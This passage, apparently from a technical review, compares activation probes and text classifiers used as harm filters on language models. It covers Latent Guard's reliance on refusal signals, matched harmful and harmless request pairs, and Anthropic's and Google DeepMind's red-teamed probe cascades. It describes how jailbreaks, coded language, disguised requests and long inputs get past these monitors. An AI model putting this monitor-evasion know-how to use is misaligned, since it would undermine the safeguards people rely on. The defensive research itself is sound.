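Suppose the two monitors give identical scores, and the prompts that only A refused score higher than those that only B refused in 70% of comparisons. Then π(A) is 0.7. The prompts that only B refused score higher in the other 30%, so π(B) is 0.3 and Π is 0. Π is also 0 for any score that all models share, such as a text guard's. If each monitor instead follows its own model's refusals, with π(A) at 0.75 and π(B) at 0.65, Π is 0.4 out of a maximum of 1.

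To estimate what Π a plan to refuse would produce, the researchers measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with a typical refusal word. That score had a Π of 0.45 on ordinary prompts and 0.49 on reworded ones. The table gives median results for the original version of Latent Guard reading each of the two tokens.

| Result | End of instruction | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Π, ordinary prompts | 0.04 | 0.23 |
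| Π, reworded prompts | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| AUROC for harm, reworded prompts | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Harmful reworded prompts caught | 23% | 44% |

For the last row, the researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The model itself refused 32% of the harmful prompts.

The Π values support Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two tokens hold different signals, and extend it to more models. The score at the end of the instruction barely depends on an individual model's decisions. A low Π doesn't guarantee a sound judgment, though, because any part of the plan to refuse that all models share would also cancel out.

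The judgment at the end of the instruction was weak. A TF-IDF classifier ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models. The classifier had 20 times as much training data, but it still did better when both had the same examples. The researchers also put harmful and harmless requests in the same kinds of jailbreak wording and added together two error rates: the share of harmful prompts that were passed and the share of harmless ones that were flagged. Guessing would give a total of 1. Latent Guard scored 0.78–0.96, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50.

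How the threshold is set may explain why Latent Guard looked so much better in 2025. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts, a linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful prompts that models answered and 79% of the jailbreaks they answered, which resembles the earlier success. But at the same threshold the probe also flagged 35% of harmless prompts with altered wording, and Latent Guard flagged 30%, false positives that would not show up in a test using only harmful prompts.

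Mishra and colleagues also questioned how Zhao and colleagues had identified harmful instructions that models accepted. For the end-of-instruction analysis, Zhao and colleagues labelled replies from runs without the formatting tokens that normally follow the instruction. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this with Llama-3-8B, the number of supposedly accepted harmful prompts rose from 39 to 226, but only 10% of the 226 replies complied. The refusal rate fell mostly because replies were incoherent. The "accepted" group therefore probably included some instructions that the model had never agreed to follow.

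### What the signal before the reply contains

The monitor caught a median of 44% of harmful prompts across models, compared with 32% for refusals. The median gain within a model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. The gain was clear in 12 of the 15 models, and none showed a loss that was clearly more than chance.

Mishra and colleagues attribute the gain to a more sensitive reading of the refusal decision. Monitors they built to separate refused prompts from answered ones did about as well, catching 40–45%. If the monitor were judging harm, training it on more examples of harm should have helped. But a linear probe at this token beat refusals by 8.2 points with 100 examples of each class and fell 2.5 points below them with 2,000. The probe's Π also fell, from 0.25 to 0.12, so it got worse as it tracked the model's decision less closely.

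The prompts behind the gain support the same conclusion. Out of 100 harmful prompts, a typical model refuses 32. The monitor misses 6% of these, or about 2, and flags 18% of the other 68, or about 12. But the researchers counted a prompt as answered whenever the reply lacked a phrase from a fixed list, such as an apology. A language model judged that only 13 of 135 such replies, taken from three models, gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or toned-down answers, or refusals in different words. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from reluctant replies that the phrase list missed.

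One harmless prompt shows the difference between the two tokens. It asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the instruction, where the word "murder" triggered it. Gemma-3-12B refused, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the token just before the reply, where it repeated the model's mistake.

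The pattern held across the 38 monitors. Those with a Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain over refusals of at most 3 points, while those with a Π of 0.25 or more gained 4–10 points. No monitor had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. The link between Π and gain was weaker among monitors that read the same token, so the choice of token accounts for part of it.

Some monitors that were largely independent of refusals did much better when the threshold depended only on harmless prompts with alarming words. Probes with 2,000 training examples per class then caught 47–57 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusals did, while a text classifier trained on the same examples gained only 3 points. But the training had moved the probes' false alarms from alarming words to jailbreak wording. At the same threshold, the linear probe at the end of the instruction flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak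 wording, while models refused 4%.

These results do not rule out that the model really judges harm before it replies. In a sample of 12 flagged prompts that models had supposedly answered, three or four replies began to comply fully. If careful labelling showed that such cases were common, the monitor would be more than a sensitive detector of refusals. The study also tested only fairly simple monitors at two tokens, so it would have missed a judgment spread over several tokens. It did not separate requests that name a hazard from requests that describe one without naming it.

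For comparison, the researchers tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a request and a written definition of harm and returns a probability. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 67% of the harmful reworded prompts and 52% of those that models had supposedly answered. It had no access to activations, so a capable text filter could catch many harmful prompts that the internal monitors missed. However, Jev needs a separate call for every prompt, and its developer has not disclosed its size or training data.

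Karne attributed the weakness that filters and refusals share to their reliance on blunt wording. Mishra and colleagues think this explanation fits a monitor that reads the model's activations at the end of the instruction. For activations just before the reply, they see a simpler cause, that the monitor is detecting the model's decision to refuse.

### Asking the model to classify the request first

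Models judged harm well when Wang and colleagues asked them to, so a probe might work better if the model had just been asked to judge the message. David and Fomin tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026). Their system follows the user's message with a short instruction to classify it as malicious or benign, and the probe reads the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, and the model replies to the original message as usual. The instruction adds 29 tokens, but the model doesn't have to process the message twice.

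They tested three models on nine collections of malicious prompts, each time leaving the test collection out of training. To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they compared it with other additions, including one that asked the model to sort the input into classes labelled only A and B. The table gives averages over the nine collections.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
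|---|---|---|---|
| Change in AUROC, classes "A" and "B" | +0.036 | +0.012 | +0.027 |
| Change in AUROC, classes "malicious" and "benign" | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.032 |
| Recall at 1% false positives, nothing added | 30.9% | 30.2% | 17.8% |
| Same, classes "A" and "B" | 22.5% | 34.4% | 35.3% |
| Same, classes "malicious" and "benign" | 50.5% | 34.7% | 42.0% |

Meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as the real ones. At a strict threshold, the real labels helped much more than the meaningless ones on Llama and somewhat more on Gemma. Part of Gemma's gain did not come from classification, because an instruction just to read the message carefully also raised recall by about 17 points. Qwen's ranking was already so good that it had little room to improve.

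With this method, the model is preparing to name a class at the end of the added instruction, so a probe that reads a plan to write "malicious" would be reading a judgment of the request. That can't be all the probe reads, since the A and B labels worked nearly as well for ranking. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. The added instruction might also lead a model to connect a description with the hazard it refers to, but they did not separately test prompts that describe a hazard without naming it.

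### Training on a handful of positive examples

A developer building a probe for one rare hazard may have very few real requests to train it on, especially ones that describe the hazard without naming it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this kind of shortage using spam emails and dishonest answers from a model. They trained probes on small numbers of these positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or a much larger set of 1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers, and compared the results.

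With one to ten positive examples, the larger supply of negative examples raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made little difference to AUROC. This suggests that plentiful harmless traffic can partly make up for a lack of harmful examples. However, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only cases where the model knew the right answer, and spam is much easier to recognise than an obscure hazard.

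The gains also mostly failed to carry over to new data. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by only 0.012 with one to ten positive examples, and recall fell by 3.1 points.

They also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the examples this way helped about as much as adding the same number of real ones. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance got worse, apparently because the probes began to learn GPT-4o mini's writing style.

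## Tests that pair harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A filter that identifies an unnamed hazard must still distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. A physician treating a poisoning, a historian writing about one and someone planning one may all describe the same substance without naming it. A probe that responds only to the substance will flag all three requests. Making the probe better at detecting indirect references could even increase false alarms, because it would then flag requests like the physician's that it had previously missed.

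In most tests of probes, the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections and concern different subjects, so a probe can do well just by recognising dangerous topics. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) therefore compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic.

### How the pairs were built

The study uses 450 pairs of requests, in sets of 70, 120, 217 and 43. In each pair, one request asks for something that would materially help to cause harm, and the other asks for legitimate work such as analysis, moderation, prevention or authorised defence. Schwarz withheld the texts because some contain sensitive instructions. A mild pair built to the same rules might be a request to write a scam email and a request to label one for a spam filter. The study does not separate requests that name a hazard from requests that describe it without naming it, so it tests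 whether a filter can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones after recognising the topic.

Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one by hand. No second person checked the labels, but an automated judge agreed with 94% of them. The judge also assessed each pair once in each order. It rated the two requests as sharing a topic 93% of the time but as having the same framing only 72% of the time, so differences in wording may have helped some filters. Leaving out every pair with a disputed or uncertain label changed no AUROC by more than about 0.02.

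The main probe uses a difference-of-means direction, a method adapted from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026). Schwarz trained it on broad collections of requests, taking the harmful ones from AdvBench, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of a separate group of those harmful requests. Schwarz then used the same probe and threshold for every pair. The test covered five open models, including versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B modified not to refuse requests.

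### Good ranking without a usable threshold

On broad data, all five probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly. The table compares these results with those on the main set of 70 pairs. The last column shows false alarms on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
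|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

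The probe on Llama gave the harmful request the higher score in 58 of the 70 pairs. But at its threshold of about 8.9, it flagged all 70 harmful requests (100% recall) and 69 of the 70 harmless ones (a 98.6% false-positive rate). On these requests, it was barely more useful than a filter that flags everything.

For example, suppose a harmful request about scam emails scores 14 and its harmless twin scores 12, while a harmful request about picking locks scores 11 and its harmless twin scores 9.5. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but all four scores are above the threshold of 8.9. Raising the threshold to 13 would let both harmless requests through, but it would also miss the harmful request about locks. No single threshold works for both pairs, because the topic affects the scores more than the requested action does. A filter in use scores each request on its own, with no harmless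 twin for comparison.

A shuffling test supports this explanation. When Schwarz matched each harmful request with a harmless one from another pair in the same broad category, Llama's probe ranked about 71% of the new pairs correctly, compared with 83% of the original pairs. Sharing a specific topic therefore made ranking easier. The difference was smaller for Qwen 2.5 32B (88% of the new pairs and 93% of the original pairs) and could be due to chance.

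The threshold from the broad data was badly placed for these pairs, but a better one removed only some of the errors. When Schwarz chose each threshold using some of the pairs and tested it on the others, the five probes still misclassified 23–33% of requests, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe for Llama misclassified 46 of 140 requests.

The other three sets gave similar results. Across all 450 pairs, Llama's probe flagged every harmful request and 447 of the harmless ones. The probe on Qwen 2.5 32B had the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged 237 harmless requests, along with 400 harmful ones.

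Schwarz named this pattern an "entanglement wall" and set numerical criteria for it in advance. The probes on Llama and the two Mistral models met all the criteria. The evidence for the Qwen models was mixed, partly because their probes' true error rates after the threshold was reset might be below the 20% minimum. An entanglement wall is a limit of particular probes and does not imply that activations can never support the right decision.

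The trained methods that Llorente-Saguer tested all had AUROCs above 0.96, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate varied more than ten times as much as their AUROCs. The harm direction also depended on how the probe combined tokens. Two ways of combining them gave directions 73° apart, when unrelated directions would be 90° apart.

### Other filters trained on the same broad data

Schwarz trained three other kinds of probe on the same broad data: logistic regression, a support vector machine that can draw a curved boundary, and a small neural network. They flagged only 0–21% of the harmless requests in the main set but caught just 20–67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression on Mistral Small 24B came closest to a useful balance, catching 47 of 70 harmful requests and flagging 5 of 70 harmless ones. If it were the first filter in a cascade, the 23 harmful requests it missed would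 never reach the second filter.

Two TF-IDF classifiers trained on the same data separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones much less accurately than the probes did. The word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.535 and the one based on short strings of characters had 0.567, although both had scored above 0.97 on broad data. They flagged 73–79% of the harmful requests and 66–80% of the harmless ones. The activations therefore contained information that these word and character counts did not capture.

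A text guard is a stronger baseline than TF-IDF. An earlier version of the study reports that Llama Guard 3, in its mode for judging replies, flagged about 65% of the harmful requests in the set of 43 pairs and none of the harmless ones. In the current version's set of 43 pairs, the main probes flag 84–100% of the harmful requests and 47–100% of the harmless ones. The guard strikes a better balance between catching harmful requests and avoiding false alarms, though the sample is small. The earlier version also reports AUROCs of 0.59–0.69 for probes on 163 pairs, which is the range that Mishra and colleagues cite.

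### What better training recovered

Probes did much better when their training data included pairs on the same topic. Schwarz trained logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks on part of the main set, never splitting a pair between training and test data. On three models, AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995. With thresholds chosen on the training pairs, the probes misclassified 4–11% of requests. Probes trained on the main set still had AUROCs of 0.930–0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs. The activations therefore contained information that separated most of the harmful requests from the harmless ones, but probes trained on broader data had not used it well.

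Text classifiers also recovered with matched training. AUROC on the main set rose to 0.955 for the word-count classifier and 0.954 for the character-count classifier. A classifier using MiniLM, a small model that represents the meaning of text as a vector, reached 0.908. These classifiers misclassified 12–20% of requests, still more than the probes did. But text alone was enough for most of the improvement in ranking, and in a separate analysis, adding predictions from activations to a text classifier did not improve its ranking.

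This also suggests that the wording of the pairs contains clues to the right answer. For example, requests for analysis or moderation may share verbs such as "classify" and "review". A filter that relied on such words could fail when a physician asked for practical help or an attacker presented a request as research.

In Schwarz's earlier version, classifiers trained on pairs did worse when tested on a category or batch of pairs left out of training. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the harmful requests in the pairs, they flagged 80–100% of XSTest's harmless prompts. So training on matched pairs can replace one shortcut with another, much as Karne's retrained guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm.

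A larger and more varied reference collection also helped, even without any of the test pairs in training. It contained 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, of which Schwarz used 3,008 for training and the rest to check the results. The most successful method, a whitened mean difference, uses the direction

v = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where μ⁺ − μ⁻ is the difference-of-means direction and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary within each group and which ones vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which requests differ for reasons other than harm, such as their topic. In the simplest case, where the activations vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that activation's variance. A difference of 2 with a variance of 4 then counts for 0.5, while a difference of 1 with a variance of 0.5 counts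 for 2.

This method had an AUROC of 0.945–0.974 on the main set and ranked all 70 pairs correctly in each of the three models tested. A related method, local covariance, estimates Σ separately for each request, using the 250 most similar reference examples, half of them harmful. Its AUROC was 0.943–0.964.

Schwarz then set thresholds using only the reference collection. At these thresholds, both methods caught 95% of the harmful reference requests set aside for checking and flagged one of the 479 harmless ones. The table shows the range across the three models when Schwarz applied the same thresholds to the pairs.

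| Set | Whitened: harmful flagged | Whitened: harmless flagged | Local: harmful flagged | Local: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 pairs | 94–97% | 16–26% | 87–94% | 13–16% |
| 120 pairs | 83–88% | 6–13% | 72–83% | 5–8% |
| 217 pairs | 81–85% | 5–7% | 56–70% | 5–6% |
| 43 pairs | 81–91% | 9–14% | 77–79% | 9–12% |

These filters are far more useful than the main probes, but their false-positive rate still rose from 0.2% on the reference collection to at least 5% on the pairs. The results may also overstate how well the filters work, because Schwarz chose the two methods after seeing that they ranked the pairs well. The methods differed from the main probes in their training data, prompt formatting and the way they combined tokens, so the study can't show which change helped most.

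The protected model may also judge a request better than a probe's score suggests. Qwen 2.5 32B was asked to pick the more harmful request in each of 151 pairs, shown in both orders. It chose correctly in both orders for 144 pairs (95%), while a probe on the same model ranked 132 pairs (87%) correctly. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that models judge harm well when asked directly. However, comparing two requests is easier than deciding whether to allow one.

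### Why false alarms on XSTest differed so much

The main probes flagged at most 3 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts but 48–69 of the 70 harmless requests in the main set. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes short harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" Many of their harmful counterparts keep the alarming word but change the subject, for instance from killing a Python process to killing a person, so a probe can pass many of the harmless questions by detecting that their subject is harmless. Schwarz's pairs keep the topic and change the requested action, so detecting the topic doesn't help. Only a minority of XSTest's prompts are about dangerous subjects, for example requests for definitions and questions about historical events.

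Wang and colleagues' probes, by contrast, flagged 40–80% of the same harmless prompts. Those probes were support vector machines, but the type of classifier probably doesn't explain the difference, since Schwarz's support vector machines flagged none of these prompts.

Training data and thresholds are more likely explanations. Schwarz placed each threshold just below the scores of most harmful AdvBench requests, which are mainly blunt commands. An XSTest question caused a false alarm only if it scored almost as high as one of those commands. Wang and colleagues trained some of their probes on harmful questions and harmless commands, so those probes may have flagged XSTest prompts partly because they were questions. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

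A filter doesn't need much understanding to pass XSTest, either. Schwarz's TF-IDF classifiers flagged only 12 and 2 of its 250 harmless prompts, although they could barely rank harmful requests above harmless ones in the matched pairs. Schwarz's activation sensor did much worse, flagging 63–70% of the same XSTest prompts. It checks whether the model's activations during the opening words of its reply are closer to harmful or harmless reference examples. On the main set of pairs, the sensor caught 90–99% of harmful requests but also flagged 46–74% of harmless ones. Its AUROC there was 0.88–0.95, so it ranked the requests well but its threshold was too low.

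Thresholds also carried over poorly in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which reports tests of probes trained on XSTest. On XSTest, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878–0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, the probes had AUROCs of 0.669–0.840 and the text classifier had 0.640. The probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts, but no more than 3% of ordinary instructions. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of those in OR-Bench.

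A developer would need to test a filter on requests from professionals who work with a hazard, and on many more than the 70 harmless requests in Schwarz's main set. With only 70, one false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by 1.4 percentage points, so the set is too small to show whether a filter meets a limit of 1%.

### When the request does not show who is asking

Schwarz labelled each request by the action it asked for and excluded any whose purpose was unclear. Real requests may not reveal their purpose. A physician and an attacker could type the same question about a substance described but not named, and a text filter that reads only the request would have to treat them alike. So would a probe, because the same model produces the same activations from the same input. The earlier conversation might help, but users can invent a profession or a reason for asking. Schwarz tested only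 single requests in English and did not include attackers who adapt to a filter.

Proof of a user's role or authorisation could separate requests that look identical. Schwarz suggests using such evidence directly in access decisions, alongside usage limits and human review, but did not test this. In such a system, a high probe score could lead to a check of the user's authorisation instead of an automatic refusal.

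## Developers' measurements of attack resistance and computing cost

In an adaptive attack, someone tries to defeat a filter by adjusting to its responses or design, for example by changing a refused request and trying again. A fixed set of test prompts doesn't capture this. Anthropic has paid people to attack its filters this way, and Google DeepMind has had a language model rewrite harmful requests to get past its own filters. Both companies also compared how much computing probes and text filters need. Neither is known to have published separate results for requests that describe a hazard without naming it, so their work bears on such requests only as evidence about the filters in general.

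### Reusing the model's own computation

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, released in early 2025, were two text classifiers, one for requests and one for replies. Anthropic reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for filters that need less computation because they reuse the protected model's activations. They trained each candidate on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions in altered forms and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked the first Constitutional Classifiers. For comparison, they trained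 separate text classifiers from smaller models, which needed 0.6% to 25% as much computation as the protected model.

| Filter | Assumed extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% text classifier |
| Probe on each token, with smoothed scores | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
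| Retrained copy of the model's last layer | 4.25% | Close to the 25% text classifier |

The computing figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential. Performance means recall averaged over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, weighting each tenfold range equally. The researchers preferred this to standard AUROC, which depends mostly on false-positive rates too high for a deployed filter.

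The added question was whether the prompt sought harmful biological information, and it included a warning that such content might be in code. The probe applied at the end of this question did about as well overall as the probe that scored each token of the original prompt, even though the question should have helped with disguised requests.

The people who wrote the 2,500 prompts had been trying to get past other classifiers on other models, and nobody had attacked the new filters directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. They called for adaptive red-teaming before anyone relied on the results.

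### From an exchange classifier to a cascade

Anthropic did that testing for its next system, Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in January 2026. They built it in four steps: an exchange classifier, a cascade of two text classifiers, a probe, and a combination of probe and text classifier. Attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $35,000. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it drew answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

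Attackers found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 attempts on the earlier pair of filters. On the exchange classifier, which sees both sides of the conversation, they found 2 in 226,000 attempts, less than half the rate. Some of the attacks that worked on the earlier filters used coded language, which is the closest these tests come to indirect reference, but the study gives no separate success rate for them.

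Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one kind of disguise and to 32.3% with another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy less.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, since a larger model now read the replies. To reduce this cost, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade with a smaller text classifier as the first stage. The average cost per exchange is

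C = c1 + p · c2

where c1 is the cost of the first filter, c2 is the cost of the second, and p is the share of exchanges that the first passes on. Suppose the first filter costs 10 units, the second costs 30, and 10% of exchanges go to the second. The average cost is 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 13 units, compared with 30 for using the second filter on everything. These proportions match the real cascade, in which the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic.

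The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from updating the larger classifier, which alone reduced computation by a factor of three. The cascade's screening and other changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

In the example, the first filter accounts for 10 of the 13 units of computation, so replacing it with a probe saves the most. A probe uses almost no computation, and the one in Anthropic's final system passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The average then falls to roughly 0.055 × 30 = 1.65 units, about an eighth of 13. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same eightfold saving.

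A cascade also limits recall, because the second filter receives only the requests that the first one passes on. If a probe passes on 60% of the requests that describe a hazard, and the text classifier behind it recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches 57%. A text classifier that recognises descriptions well is therefore of little use behind a probe that doesn't respond to them. A developer can lower the probe's threshold to pass on more requests, but this raises p and the amount of computation.

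### How token scores become one decision

Anthropic's probe scores every token of the exchange as the model writes. At each token, it joins the activations from all the model's layers into one list and computes a weighted sum. The researchers estimate that a probe of this kind on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, or about 20,000 times as many.

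Reading every layer at every token could help a probe detect hazards that are described but not named. In the studies of two-hop questions and everyday objects, the missing name was often readable only at certain layers and tokens. Reading all of them avoids having to choose the right ones in advance. In Anthropic's tests, the probe did best when it read all layers.

Before comparing the scores with the threshold, the system smooths them with the same kind of running average as the monitor in *AERIC*.

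Suppose the running average is −3, the threshold is 0, and each new token's score counts for 10% of the updated average. One token with a score of 9 raises the average only to −1.8, so the reply continues. If the model instead writes tokens that each score 3, the average passes 0 at the seventh, and one crossing is enough for the system to flag the whole exchange.

During training, the researchers instead used a plain average over 16 tokens, which worked better than much shorter or longer windows. Smoothing could weaken the signal from a brief description in the request. The probe may still detect the hazard in the reply, because an answer about the described substance will usually discuss it for many tokens.

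Training such a probe raises a further problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same innocent question before one of them turns to weapons. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight the error at token t by

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / (sum of exp(z̄(s)/τ) over all tokens s)

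where z̄(t) is the smoothed score and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ = 1, a token scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. The opening of a harmful conversation can then keep a low score at little cost in training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation carries a heavy penalty. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

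### Combining the probe with a text classifier

The researchers compared the Claude Sonnet 4 probe with their two text classifiers on about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges. None of the people who produced these exchanges had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost as many as the larger one, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. However, it flagged benign scientific requests more often, which isn't apparent when the threshold is set on general conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

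Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone, and fewer than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights using the same exchanges they tested on, which slightly favours the combinations, though equal weights did nearly as well. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did, which suggests that their errors were more independent. This is more encouraging than Karne's finding that combined monitors tended to miss the same requests.

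The study's largest reported saving in compute comes from these stored exchanges. The researchers ran the Haiku classifier only when the probe's score passed a threshold, then averaged the two scores. This stopped more attacks than running the Haiku classifier on everything and used a hundredth of the compute. By the formula above, only about 1% of the traffic used to estimate compute can have reached the Haiku classifier.

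The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in the same way. For each exchange that the probe passes on, it computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the exchange would pass, although the probe alone would have flagged it. The text classifier can correct some of the probe's false alarms on scientific questions this way.

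This system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier from the first step. Anthropic estimates that running it on Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to the computation.

### Results of red-teaming and of a month on real traffic

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

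| System | Cost relative to the earlier pair | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of text classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

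The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the earlier pair's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts. If attacks were found at random, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time at that rate, and about half the time at the rate for the cascade of text classifiers. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards after testing the first two systems. The evidence that the probe saved computation without an obvious loss of protection is much stronger than the evidence that it improved protection.

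Results also depend on the attacker. Participants in the reward programme for the cascade of text classifiers found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found more sophisticated weaknesses when they had deeper access. In November 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic新AI红客来了* that an automated system from Anthropic had found more serious biological jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other.

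The 0.05% rate comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. The rate counts every flagged request, including any that were harmful, although Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless requests. Anthropic also calls it an 87% drop from the first Constitutional Classifiers, which had a rate of 0.38% in early 2025. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that the table gives for Anthropic's later version of the earlier pair. The cascade without a probe flagged a smaller share of requests than the final system did.

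If 10 in a million requests are harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 490 of the system's 500 flags per million would be false.

### Long inputs and the probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind published its work on probes in the same month and now uses probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues studied requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained their probes on 3,175 short requests and conversations. The probes used only the input's activations, taken from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash.

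Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so a request may arrive with a large amount of code. Probes trained on short inputs failed badly on long ones. The simplest, a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, missed 14% of short harmful requests and 99% of long ones. If a harmful passage of 200 tokens scores 5 on each token, and every other token in a million-token input scores −1, the average is −0.9988, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the passage.

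Using the highest token scores avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a few in a million harmless tokens are likely to score high. Four designs that did this missed at most 0.4% of the long harmful inputs but flagged 7% to 82% of the long harmless ones.

The design that the researchers selected for further tests is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens:

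average(t) = (sum of α(j) · v(j)) / (sum of α(j)), for the ten tokens j ending at t

Here v(j) is the score of token j and α(j) is a learned weight. The probe's final score is the highest of these averages, so a short harmful passage can determine it, but one odd token is less likely to make the probe flag the text.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that perform best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the best ones again relied on the highest scores in the input. The table compares several probes with Gemini models that read the text and follow a fixed instruction to classify it.

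| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 6.2% |
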